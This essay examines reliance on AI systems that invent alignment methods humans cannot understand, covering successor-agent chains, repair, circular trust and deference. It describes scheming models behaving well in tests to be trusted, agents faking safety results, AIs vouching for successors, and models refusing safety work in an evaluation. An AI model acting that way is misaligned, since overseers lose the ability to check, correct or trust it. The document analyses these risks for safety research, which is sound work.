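# Dependence on the AI that produced an alignment method when humans cannot understand it

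## What it means to depend on the AI that made an alignment method

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. An alignment method is a procedure for doing this, such as a way of training or testing a model. Human researchers invented these methods for most of the field's history, but AI systems now invent some of them, and the leading companies expect to hand over much more of the work. Methods invented by AI could come to work for reasons that no human can follow. If the model then changed and a method stopped working, people might be unable to repair or replace it and would have to go back to the AI that produced it. They would have little besides that AI's assurance that the repair was sound, and the same AI might also be helping to build its own successors and vouching for them. Few authors set out this whole argument. Its parts come from work on automated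 research and AI oversight, and some of the most informative evidence comes from neighbouring fields such as mathematics.

### Why developers want AI to invent the methods

One simple alignment method targets sycophancy, a model's habit of giving up a correct answer because the user believes something else. The developer first gets the model to produce answers that don't give in to the user, for instance by adjusting its internal activity while it writes, and then trains the model on those answers. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in August 2026 that 98% of the methods its AI research agents proposed against sycophancy used this technique, which the agents had found in published research. It is easy to understand why this works, since the model can already give the better answer and needs practice giving it.

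Handing this kind of work to AI appeals to developers partly because there are too few researchers. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes a field with far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Roughly 100 people worked full time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about six times as many did by 2025, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* AI systems are also speeding up their own development. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (Chen, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026). Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, thinks full automation of AI research could take anywhere from several months to several years, but he calls this forecast extremely uncertain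 (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026).

Hiring could in principle fix a shortage of staff, but it would not solve the other problem, which Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever raised in 2023 when they led alignment work at OpenAI. They wrote that existing techniques rely on humans supervising the AI, and that humans will not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. They proposed building an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one and having it look for new techniques. This problem matters more for dependence than the staff shortage does, because developers will most want AI-made methods for the systems that humans can't reliably supervise.

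In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) divides the work into three jobs: running experiments, working out what alignment should mean and how to measure it, and directly making a particular system more aligned. Experiments are the easiest to automate and tend to produce a procedure that can be repeated, whereas direct work may produce only a better-behaved model.

### The plan as a series of agents

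The clearest sketch of the plan comes from critics of it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, who work at the British government's AI Security Institute, picture AI development as a numbered sequence of agents, each more capable than the one before. Many copies of Agent 0 work alongside human researchers on ways to align Agent 1. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of

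P(Agent 1 is not scheming | evidence),

where scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. If the estimate is good enough, the developers deploy Agent 1, and one of its jobs is to help align and assess Agent 2. Agent 2 then does the same for Agent 3, and so on towards systems far beyond human ability. Each model in such a series is a generation.

The plan requires that Agent 0 is not scheming, and it rests on the hope that the gap between successive agents stays small enough for each to manage the next. Bowkis and colleagues add in a footnote that if Agent 1 will also do alignment research, the people assessing it must estimate whether anyone will be able to judge that research well enough to assess Agent 2.

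Humans do less at each stage of handing alignment research to AI. Early on, agents run experiments, build tests and monitor other models, while people choose the targets and weigh the evidence. Later, the agents invent the research approaches and the measures of success, and they increasingly write the safety assessments, using concepts that drift away from the ones humans know. People then resemble a funding body reading its grantees' reports. The next stage is deference, in which AI systems both do and judge the work, and humans no longer check it. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 Anthropic essay on where this trend might end, describes what happens to the alignment problem under fully self-building AI as something the company is "least certain about".

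Researchers have already tried one step of the chain on a small scale. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The corrected model came close to the released model's alignment scores. Sonnet 5 could supply only training data and was not allowed to invent a new training method.

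### What a human can and cannot follow

A method is legible if a competent human can follow both how it proceeds and why it works. The sycophancy technique is legible, and so are some methods that look bizarre. Wen and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on training a strong model from a weaker model's labels, and they described one of the resulting ideas, "Overlap Density", as alien. It grades every training example by four signals, one of which is whether the examples that the strong model represents in similar ways have the same label. It then trains on the half with the higher grades. People might never have tried this. But the recipe takes up less than a page and includes a reason for each signal, and Wen and colleagues still counted their agents' ideas as understandable.

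Suppose instead that the recipe had four hundred signals, with weights found by a long search and no rationale for any of them. A programmer could read every line and run it, but nobody could say why it worked or when it would stop working. Such a method is opaque, meaning that no human can understand why it works, even if its steps are visible.

Mathematics has a real case of this kind. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing arguments that a computer can check, and independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several checking programs. Alpöge published no version in ordinary prose, and *Human Mathematicians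 Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) describes colleagues scrambling to make sense of the code. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Anyone who adopts an opaque alignment method has weaker grounds for trusting it than someone who accepts an opaque proof. De Toffoli and Duede point out in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that readers of a traditional proof need not rely on testimony, since in principle anyone can check it alone. People no longer understand the Riemann proof, but they can still check it independently, because the checking programs are separate from the AI that found the argument. Alignment has no such checker, and as Bowkis and colleagues observe, developers cannot test a dangerous system where it could do serious harm. They rely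 instead on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, and then have to judge how much that evidence is worth.

Some methods have no steps to read because they work through a learned object, such as a set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts inside a neural network. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes one example, "introspection adapters", which researchers train so that a model will report behaviours it picked up in earlier training. People can read the procedure that produces an adapter, but the adapter itself is as hard to read as any other piece of a neural network.

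"No human can follow it" can also describe two situations that call for different responses. In the first, people have not understood the method yet. The Riemann proof seems to be an example. Zador, who writes as an outsider to mathematics, reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. The obstacle is its length, which patient work can overcome. The prominent mathematician Terence Tao has called for his field to give more credit for this work of digesting proofs.

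A method may also be beyond human understanding, however well it is explained. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen. The argument for the method might use concepts with no human counterpart, or it might rest on rules of thumb that an AI has distilled from more data than a person could ever survey. It will often be hard to tell from outside whether people can't understand a method or just haven't understood it yet. And if a new generation of AI arrives every few months, a method that would take people two years to understand is, in practice, beyond them too.

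### When a method needs work

If an alignment method works, anyone who has the recipe can run it again on the same model for the same uses, even if nobody understands it, just as people take medicines whose mechanism nobody knows. They don't need the AI that invented the method until something changes, such as the model or its uses.

The change may be a larger model. Wen and colleagues warn that ideas found on small models may fail on large ones, and vice versa. It may be a new architecture. Anthropic acknowledges that further progress could require replacing the Transformer, the design all current frontier models use. Further training of the same model can also undo what a method achieved, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether their gains would last through extensive later training on other tasks. A new use also counts as a change, even if the model stays the same. Seth Herd, an alignment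 researcher at the Astera Institute, told Transformer that good behaviour in a chatbot is very little evidence about how the system will behave when it works far more independently. Sometimes a fault is discovered while the model is in use. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to have no test, because they are new in the most advanced models or were too minor in weaker ones for anyone to measure.

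Such changes create three tasks. Maintaining a method means finding and repairing faults in it while it is in use. Adapting it means changing it to work on a new model or under new conditions. Re-deriving it means arriving at it again, or at an equally good method, without the system that first produced it.

Knowing the reasons helps with all of these. In the April experiment, for example, one of the AI-made methods worked on mathematics but failed on code. Wen and colleagues could explain that it relied on guesses the strong model made without any training, and that those guesses were much poorer for code. Someone who knows this also knows what to change, or at least where not to use the method. Without the explanation, they would have had to choose between tinkering at random and asking the agents.

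Humans can also be able to do one of these tasks without the AI but not another. With a learned object, people who have the training procedure may be able to produce a fresh copy for a new model but not know how to fix a fault in the old one. A single verdict on whether humans "can manage without the AI" is therefore likely to mislead.

The AI model that produced a method, or the team of copies that did, is its originating system. If only that system can maintain the method, users may face lock-in, where leaving is so difficult or expensive that they stay even when they would prefer not to. They may also fall into circular trust, where they rely on an AI's assurance about a method or a successor when the grounds for trusting that AI rest on its own work or the work of similar AIs. A rival system that could take over maintenance would reduce lock-in, which comes mostly from the difficulty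 and expense of leaving. It would help less with circular trust if it had similar training and shared the same blind spots.

### Where things stand

No one has yet reported using an alignment method that is fully opaque. Anthropic said in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), its summary of the April experiment, that it could still interpret what its agents had done and why, but that this might not last. The models' ideas could become much harder to verify, or go wrong in ways that people would struggle to notice, which could lead to what Anthropic called an "alien science". Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent inventing them, but they expect hard-to-verify ideas to emerge eventually if developers reward only results. They suggest addressing this by training the agents to be legible.

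By August, experimenters had to take deliberate steps to keep methods legible. In the study by Chen and colleagues, agents produced 1,601 methods, too many for people to inspect by rerunning them. Each agent therefore had to write a short paper explaining its method before it saw any results, and an automated monitor rejected papers that did not match the code. The methods also grew more complex over the course of each run, though people can still read the papers. But Claude Opus 4.8 powered both the agents that wrote the papers and a monitor that decided which code could run, so part of the assurance already came from copies of the model being supervised.

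Writers who take seriously the prospect of alignment methods humans cannot understand hold roughly three views. Some think a method is not a safe foundation unless humans can repair it. Others think AI should maintain methods as well as invent them, because a system that can invent a method is also best placed to maintain it. A third group thinks developers can limit the dependence by what they require of a method before adopting it. These writers disagree largely over whether people can maintain what an AI made, whether such methods still work when the model changes, whether another system can take over from the original one, and whether trust in one generation of AI carries over to the next.

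## The view that humans must be able to repair what they rely on

People who hold this view would refuse to build on an opaque method even if it had passed every test so far, because they are thinking about the day it stops working. No single author makes their case from start to finish, but its parts fit together like this:

1. The conditions in which a method works will change.
2. Repairing the method after a change takes a model of why it worked.
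3. If the method is opaque, only the originating system has that model.
4. So humans must return to the originating system every time the method needs repair.
5. So they cannot judge that system's work, replace it or dismiss it.

Anyone who accepts all five steps has good reason to keep opaque methods away from AI systems whose misbehaviour would be intolerable.

Hardly anyone disputes that conditions will change, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks the changes may also arrive together. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), which he wrote, warns that a problem may come back after a first patch suppressed it, and that a fast gain in capability may break many of the properties that alignment depends on at roughly the same time. He cites human evolution as a precedent: natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, and then a burst of new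 technology, including contraception, upset many of the old assumptions at once. This is a single case, and Yudkowsky expects some readers to reject the comparison with training a neural network. But if several properties did fail together, a repair team would have trouble telling the effects of one fault from those of another.

### Why repair takes a theory

The best-known defence of the claim that repair requires understanding comes from software. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Peter Naur (1985) argued that programmers mainly produce knowledge in their own heads, and that code and documentation are secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. People who have a theory of an activity can do it well, explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. To have Newton's theory, for example, a person must know that force equals mass times acceleration,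 see how this law applies to pendulums and planets, and recognise new cases like them.

A programmer with the theory of a program can say which part of the world each piece of code deals with and why it is written that way. Above all, when new demands arise, such a programmer can change the program in a way that suits its design. Someone who has only read the code may manage a change that works, but can't tell whether it fits the design. Naur thought that no amount of documentation could provide this ability. A good change depends on seeing how the new demand resembles what the program already does, and he believed nobody could reduce that kind of resemblance to rules, any more than the resemblance between two faces or two tunes.

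He based this on practical experience. In one case, group A had written a good compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design and personal advice from group A. In several of its main proposals, it still ignored facilities that the compiler already had and that the documents discussed at length, and instead suggested patches that would have ruined the design's power and simplicity. Each time, group A spotted the problem instantly and suggested something simpler. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without group A's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but miscellaneous additions had made it useless.

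Naur's other case was a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories. The specialists who installed and repaired it worked almost entirely from their own knowledge and the annotated code, and couldn't think of any other documentation that would help. The programmers who ran it at particular sites had full documentation and guidance, yet they regularly ran into problems that the specialists solved easily.

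In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory dissolves. It may keep running and producing useful results, and its death shows only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. He held that newcomers learn a theory by working closely with people who already have it, and that reviving a dead program from its documents alone is "strictly impossible". He advised discarding the old code and letting the new team solve the problem afresh.

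An opaque alignment method would be dead in this sense from the day people adopted it, at least for human maintainers. Like a dead program, it could still perform well for a long time. *Epistemological Debt* (2026), which applies Naur's idea to AI-written software, places the harm at the moment of failure, when a repair requires reasoning that no one on hand can do. Naur's remedies would help little here. Newcomers can't learn the theory from colleagues if no human has it. Starting afresh would mean re-deriving the method, and developers will often have turned to AI because they couldn't do that themselves.

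In *Gears vs Behavior*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth gives a simpler example of what understanding adds. He describes a box with a crank and a record of everything the box has done when people turned the crank by hand. The record is no guide to what will happen when someone attaches a motor and turns the crank far faster, but anyone who has seen the gears inside can work it out.

A reasonable version of this view would require a team to share enough understanding of an alignment method to change it safely, but wouldn't require any one person to understand everything. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) points out that software development has always relied on this kind of shared understanding.

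Naur's evidence is limited for a claim as strong as "strictly impossible". He had a couple of cases, known from his own work or from people who were there, and no controlled comparison. Experiments on maintaining AI-made code now test the idea more directly. Naur is also inconsistent, because soon after ruling out revival he describes it as costly at best and liable to produce a theory that differs from the original, which suggests that it is possible.

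### What the originating system knows

The argument works only if the AI that produced a method knows why the method works, and it may not. In *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments*, Wentworth describes an experiment in which groups of people adjusted the weights on a wheel to make it roll down a ramp as fast as possible. They often reached the best settings by trial and error, without learning how the wheel worked. Their predictions of how other settings would perform hardly improved as they went along.

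An AI that found a method like the recipe with four hundred signals through thousands of trial runs might likewise be no better than its users at explaining it. Users would then depend less on that particular AI, since any other system able to repeat the search could replace it. They would be no safer, however, because no person or AI could tell them when the method was going to fail.

The originating system might also have a wrong explanation. Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in debates about alignment, distinguishes AIs that don't try hard to solve alignment from AIs that try but aren't good enough. He suspects the second problem may be more serious because it is harder to notice. Such AIs could seem well aligned and yet, on hard alignment problems, "only generate solutions that look good to humans and themselves". Dai discusses finding solutions and doesn't address maintaining them,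 but an AI with this weakness would presumably make bad repairs too, and vouch for them without intending to deceive.

One could test for this by asking the originating system for predictions. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, writes in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that people who really understood AI systems could identify strange failures in advance, where others would have to discover them by trial and error. If the originating system can correctly predict the effect of removing a component that nobody has removed before, it probably has something like a theory of its method. If it has to run the experiment to find out, it knows little more than the wheel-rollers did.

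### Intellectual debt

Jonathan Zittrain, a scholar of law and technology, uses the term "intellectual debt" for relying on answers that nobody can explain. *Intellectual Debt* (Zittrain, 2022) starts with the leaflet for the wakefulness drug modafinil, which states that the drug's mechanism is unknown. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, but nobody explained how it works until 1995. In cases like these, people benefit from an answer immediately and put off finding the explanation, much as a borrower spends money before earning it. Zittrain argues that machine learning is spreading this practice from drug discovery to many other fields.

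Such debts become worse when systems interact. Zittrain tells the story of a used biology book that two Amazon sellers were offering for $1.7 million and $2.1 million. A biologist, Michael Eisen, watched the prices and worked out the rules behind them. One seller always charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other reset its own price every day to 1.27059 times the first seller's. Each daily round therefore multiplied both prices by

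0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268.

At that rate, the price of a $50 book passes $1 million in about six weeks. Each rule made sense for the seller who used it, and Eisen could work out what had happened because both were simple. If nobody had understood the rules, he would have seen the absurd price without being able to explain it.

Medicine has a similar difficulty. Zittrain notes that as the number of drugs with unknown mechanisms grows, the number of tests needed to find harmful interactions grows exponentially. Ten drugs make 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more. Opaque alignment methods could accumulate in the same way. A developer might use one such method to train a monitor, use the monitor to filter the training data for a new model, and then apply a second opaque method to that model. If the model misbehaves, the fault could lie in either method or in their interaction, and repairing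 one could disrupt the other.

Debt also moves control from the borrower to the lender. Zittrain's last worry is about AI that gets things right and so becomes "an Oracle to which we cannot help but to return". This is close to the claim that humans would have to keep going back to the originating system, although he was writing about AI in general, not alignment methods. He still thinks intellectual debt is often worth taking on, and mainly wants society to keep track of where it has done so.

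Some software teams may already have to go back to the AI when something it helped them build breaks. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Florian Herrengt imagines a team making its fourth attempt to fix a bug. You ask the person who worked on the feature where its data comes from. That person doesn't know, so they ask Claude and get a long answer. "Neither of you has any idea whether any of it is true," Herrengt writes. Asking the AI for a better explanation may not help. One of the practitioners in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) warns that a plausible explanation from an AI doesn't necessarily leave people with lasting understanding. Practitioners also find that the loss of understanding can go unnoticed as long as the code works and the tests pass.

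### Alignment writers who come close to the argument

Among alignment writers, Wentworth develops this argument most fully, though across separate essays. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, from 2023, begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. The expert tries to explain that this is impossible, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks people who hand alignment research to an AI would be in the client's position. They wouldn't know what to ask for, and they would need some expertise even to tell a real expert from a confident fraud. Worse, they wouldn't notice when the work had failed and so couldn't fix it, which makes the problem "inherently unsolvable by iteration".

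This supports the claim that humans couldn't judge what they got back, but it doesn't cover the upkeep of a method already in use. Wentworth covers that in *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments*, where he argues that solutions people reach without understanding "need to be rebuilt when conditions change". His examples come from fields such as marketing, drug discovery and financial trading. Together the two essays supply most of the argument, but Wentworth doesn't combine them into a case against opaque alignment methods.

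A reviewer of the outsourcing essay objected that it ignores the main hope of those who favour outsourcing, which is that checking an idea is easier than inventing it. People can often follow a solution they would never have found. The objection is a good one for legible methods, such as the "Overlap Density" recipe. It is much weaker for opaque methods, because people can't follow them. To check those, people would need an equivalent of the Riemann proof's checking programs, which alignment lacks.

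Wentworth's own remedy is for humans to learn more about alignment. He expects a client who understands somewhat more to catch somewhat more of the errors. If he is right, a method that people half understand is noticeably safer than one they don't understand at all, and the view needn't require people to understand a method completely before relying on it.

Yudkowsky supports this view less than he first appears to. He wants justified confidence that the AI won't kill everyone, and would take it from any source. When he describes what he would accept as a solution, he writes, "I no longer care how it works." Human understanding matters to him as a way of getting that confidence, and he doesn't ask that people be able to do the repairs. He does point out that people in the thirteenth century could have studied the design of an air conditioner and still not understood why cold air came out,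 because the design relies on physical laws they didn't know. This example suits the argument for repair well, but he uses it to explain how a superintelligence could defeat people, not to set a standard for alignment methods.

### Whether people really "cannot" repair an opaque method

An invented example helps show how much of the argument still holds. A developer trains its models with an opaque method that has 20 components, such as data filters and extra terms in the reward. After a model upgrade, the share of test conversations in which the model deceives the user rises from 1% to 6%. The developer doesn't want to ask the AI that produced the method for help.

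The team can still experiment. It retrains the new model with one component switched off, measures deception again, and does the same for each of the other 19. That takes 20 runs. If no single component is to blame, two of them may be clashing, and the number of pairs to try is

20 × 19 / 2 = 190.

Turning off each component and each pair of components takes 210 runs. If each run takes two days and the team can do ten at a time, it finishes in six weeks. Suppose deception falls back to 1% when components 7 and 13 are both off. The team has then repaired the method without understanding it or asking the AI, so it is not literally true that humans cannot repair a method they don't understand.

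But the team knows only which components matter, not why, and it can't yet be sure that the repair is real. If the deception test has a one-in-twenty chance of showing an improvement where there is none, 210 runs will produce about ten false successes. Repeating the promising runs would eliminate most of these, but choosing the variant with the best score may still favour models whose deception is harder to detect. Yudkowsky argues more generally that training against any detector of bad intentions partly removes the intentions and partly hides them.

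Components 7 and 13 may also have been there for a reason. In *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments*, Wentworth retells the history of manioc, a root crop that contains cyanide. The South Americans who first grew it removed the poison through long processing that seemed pointless, and they may not have been able to explain why they did it. The Portuguese took the plant to Africa without those steps. People who ate a lot of it over many years fell ill, and the illness was hard to trace to the plant. A team that switches off two components because the deception score improves could be making the same mistake, if those components protected against something its tests don't measure.

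When the next model arrives, the team has no reason to expect the same repair to work, and may have to repeat all 210 runs. Those runs test the 20 components only singly and in pairs. Testing them three at a time would take another 1,140 runs, and testing every on/off combination would take over a million. Components usually have more than two settings. With four alternative settings for each, the single and paired tests alone would take 3,120 runs. A comment on Wentworth's *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* argues that nobody can check every combination of settings in a complicated system, and that the trouble may come from a setting that seems unrelated to it.

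A team that understood the method might need only a run or two. It might know, for example, that component 7 relied on a habit of the old model that the new one lacks. It could confirm this quickly and check the next model for the same habit before training began. Wentworth compares understanding to a capital investment because it takes more work at the start but saves work each time the problem comes back. It may not be worth the effort for a method that will be used on only one model.

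The defensible version of the argument is that people can often repair an opaque method to some extent by trial and error, but the work is slow, they may have to repeat it for every generation, and they have weaker grounds for trusting the result. They can also stay on the old model, where the method still works, if they can accept falling behind competitors who upgrade. So nothing strictly forces them to return to the AI that produced the method. But if that AI could fix everything in an afternoon, refusing its help would mean slow work or falling behind, and accepting it would leave them with a repair they can judge only by their tests.

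### The comparison with medicine and engineering

Critics can answer that people often rely on things they don't understand, and usually benefit. Patients took aspirin for 98 years before anyone explained how it worked. Zittrain himself writes that only "the consummate pedant" would turn down a life-saving drug because its mechanism was unknown. Banks still process trillions of dollars on old software that hardly anyone wants to untangle. If people had used only what they could explain and repair, they would have had much less medicine and probably wouldn't have been much safer.

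The usual reply is that in those fields people generally notice failures and society survives them. When the Royal Bank of Scotland applied a faulty software patch in 2012, the failure was obvious because millions of customers couldn't withdraw money or make payments, and the bank spent days correcting its records. The two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max 8 killed everyone on board, but they led to a worldwide grounding of the fleet and an investigation into the design. Bowkis and colleagues describe science as working similarly. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a light-carrying aether that didn't exist, and later experiments and theory corrected them. With alignment, they argue, an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone caught the mistake. Yudkowsky thinks some of these mistakes would be final, since "we can no longer update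 on sufficiently catastrophic errors".

Aspirin also worked under easier conditions than an alignment method will. The human body barely changed between 1897 and 1995, so a century of experience with the drug remained good evidence about the next patient. Each new generation of AI makes some of the evidence from the last one out of date. A scheming model might also behave well during testing in order to pass, which a patient's body can't do in a clinical trial.

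This reply creates a difficulty for the people who make it, because if a failure would be catastrophic, being able to repair the method afterwards would not help. Understanding would have to help people see the failure coming, and Zittrain does count advance warning among the benefits of having a theory. But theories also fail without much warning. Soares points to Newtonian mechanics, which made superb predictions for centuries but would still misdirect a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. The only hints of a problem were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

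Many alignment failures are much milder than this. Users and developers can notice when a chatbot is sycophantic, and a developer can withdraw a model that turns out worse than the last one. The comparison with aspirin suits such faults well. A developer that refused an opaque method that reliably reduced sycophancy would give its users a worse product now to avoid a repair problem that might never arise.

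## The view that upkeep should pass to AI along with invention

Other researchers accept that people will have to keep going back to AI for repairs, and want to make sure that the AI is trustworthy. They think a system good enough to invent alignment methods is also the best candidate to maintain them, so people should focus on choosing and testing that system. They mostly write about handing over alignment research as a whole, which would include upkeep, and seldom about opaque methods in particular.

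### Judging the maker as well as the product

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation from process-focused evaluation. For a new textbook on string theory, output-focused evaluation means studying its claims and trying to work out whether they are right. Process-focused evaluation means checking the authors' reputation and whether other physicists reviewed the book. Most people who rely on such a book can only evaluate it the second way.

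People often judge something partly by examining it and partly by what they know about whoever produced it. A detective believes Bob's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't have made up a story that good. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a manager who reviews an employee's code may catch all the honest mistakes but miss bugs that the employee hid on purpose. The review is still good enough if the manager has good reason to think the employee isn't hiding any.

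When people can't evaluate the reasoning behind an alignment method, they can still measure how the method performs and examine the AI that made it. One approach is to study how the AI's good behaviour carries over from work people can grade to work they can't. Suppose researchers can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2, but not 3. They train a model on level 1 only and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on level 3. A developer could do the same with upkeep, by having an AI repair methods that people understand and using its record to predict how well it would repair methods they don't.

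A scheming model would defeat this test, because it could do well on the first two levels to be trusted with the third. Carlsmith therefore treats detecting and preventing scheming as an especially important part of judging the process. He also doesn't think humans must step aside once an AI can do alignment research as well as the best experts. People could keep evaluating its work as it appeared and intervene only when they found a problem.

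### Why human labour becomes too slow

The argument for going further than this is mostly about speed. Ryan Greenblatt makes it in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). He expects that AIs no smarter than the best human experts might run more than 30 times faster than people. He imagines thousands or even hundreds of thousands of copies working together for months at perhaps 50 times human speed. At that speed, each copy would do more than twelve years of work in three months.

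Joshua Clymer, a safety researcher who says he aims to make his own job unnecessary, described in February 2025 how people might supervise AI agents that do research. In his scenario, the agents complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks every day, and a person must still press a button to approve each deployment. Giving each task one minute of attention would take 21 people a full working day. If the agents were faking safety results, the person approving deployments wouldn't know. Clymer argues that a developer may already have handed control to AI in practice while humans remain formally in charge.

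Human repairs would run into the same problem. A team that needs six weeks to trace a fault by trial and error might finish after the AIs had replaced the faulty model.

In the form of deference Greenblatt has in mind, AIs would do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, deal with outside dangers such as a rival's misaligned AI, and make the strategic decisions. He also describes partial versions, in which humans keep the jobs that AIs can't yet do safely. For example, a developer could hand over the upkeep of its alignment methods but still decide when to train a stronger model.

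Greenblatt would hand over to the weakest AIs that could do the job, which would be roughly as capable as top human experts. Weaker models are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee, and they can later decide whether a stronger model should take over from them. They would still need to be good at work that gives little feedback, such as foreseeing safety problems or thinking clearly about confusing concepts. He wants the outcome to be about as acceptable as if a group of fairly virtuous safety researchers had done the work. The AIs would have to keep to this standard through the equivalent of decades of research.

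### The Basin of Good Deference

Developers probably won't get all of this right at the first attempt, and Greenblatt doesn't think they have to. He hopes the first AIs will land in what he calls the "Basin of Good Deference", where an AI is aligned, wise and competent enough to make sure its successors are more so. The image is of a ball in a bowl, which rolls back towards the centre after a small push.

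The idea resembles Paul Christiano's older one about corrigible AIs, which let people correct them and help people do so. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes his reasoning. Agents generally prefer to build other agents that share their preferences, so an AI with a distorted version of human wishes would tend to pass the distortion on. A corrigible AI might also have a slightly wrong idea of what its overseer wants, but it would know that the overseer wanted that idea to improve, so it would try to build a successor with a more accurate one. Without some such correction, small losses at each handover could add up.

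Greenblatt measures the work of staying in the basin as a "deference-goodness tax", which is the effort that AIs must spend on keeping their successors trustworthy, as a share of the effort they spend on making them more capable. Suppose the next generation would take two months to build with no effort spent on trust, and the time rises in proportion to effort. A tax of 50% adds one month. If the AIs must spend ten times as much effort on trust as on capability, which Greenblatt considers possible, the delay is 20 months. A developer three months ahead of its rivals would keep its lead after the first delay but not the second, unless its AIs found a way to gain more time, perhaps by helping to negotiate a slowdown.

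Greenblatt thinks AIs with a good start would have a pretty high chance of managing the risks, even with only a month or so of lead time over outside dangers. He tentatively puts the chance above 90%. He says it is unclear how the basin works, how easy it is to reach and whether it is real, but he is fairly confident that something like it exists.

His estimate leaves out a lot of the danger. For most of the essay he assumes that developers have dealt separately with scheming, and with anything else that could make their tests very misleading, such as sabotaged training data. But he also thinks that scheming is probably most of the remaining risk for a careful developer with months to spare. If that developer had a 60% chance of getting the good start, its overall chance of success by this route would be about

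0.6 × 0.9 = 54%.

Greenblatt also warns that deferring in a rush "poses huge risks". He would much prefer to buy more time, and favours a rushed handover only if that is impossible.

### Clymer's two conditions

Clymer asks whether passing the work to AI would be safer than keeping humans in charge, which is an easier question than whether it would be safe. Human overseers also make mistakes, and some might leak secrets or poison the training data. He thinks "passing the buck" to AI is safer if the AI agents meet two conditions. They must be more capable than the people they replace in every respect that matters for the job, and they must be trustworthy, meaning that they are about as safe as they appear in tests and will stay that way until the job is done.

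Clymer would test capability much as an employer tests job applicants. Experts would interview the AI, and staff would give it real work and see whether they could still improve on the results. A new model has no track record, but the developer could create one by removing a year or two of safety research from its training data and asking it to rediscover the results. The developer could test upkeep in a similar way, by giving the AI an old method that stopped working on a later model and seeing whether it found the repair that people eventually found. Clymer expects long tests like these to be expensive, so a developer could probably run only a few.

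Epoch AI, a research organisation, has tried something like the work test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Repairing an alignment method is a different job, but this result is a reason not to assume that a model with excellent benchmark scores would meet Clymer's first condition.

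Clymer expects the trust condition to be harder to verify. His main argument is that if agents behave safely in tests that resemble the job, and aren't faking it, they are unlikely to change suddenly when the job begins. But nobody can rehearse a job that would take humans years, so the agents would have to keep testing one another as the work became more complex. If they were all copies of one model, a single persuasive idea could spread through them and leave none to object. Clymer therefore wants agents that go wrong in different circumstances. He would also have them monitor one another so that several would have to misbehave at almost the same time to do serious harm.

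There is a little evidence on whether models can be trusted with safety research. Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute looked for sabotage by four models working as coding assistants in an AI lab (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). They confirmed no cases, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to take part, and a model that refuses the work can't do the upkeep. The lack of confirmed sabotage is mildly reassuring about those four models, but much less so about stronger ones, which might be better at hiding it.

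Tests like these also can't show whether an AI would turn down a real opportunity to do catastrophic harm, because developers can't safely offer it one. *Giving AIs safe motivations*, another essay by Carlsmith, calls this the problem of "generalization without room for mistakes".

### What happens to the argument for human repair

If an AI met both conditions, people would still depend on it for repairs, much as a patient depends on a good surgeon, because they wouldn't know why its methods worked. But the AI would make good repairs, tell people when it was unsure and let them change it or switch it off.

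Naur's compiler story gives this view some support, because the design decayed only after group A, which had written the original, was no longer there to help. A developer can store an AI model indefinitely, so the AI that invented the method can remain available. It could also work alongside its successor and pass on the theory that way, as Naur thought newcomers had to learn it. This argument assumes that the AI or its notes contain the theory.

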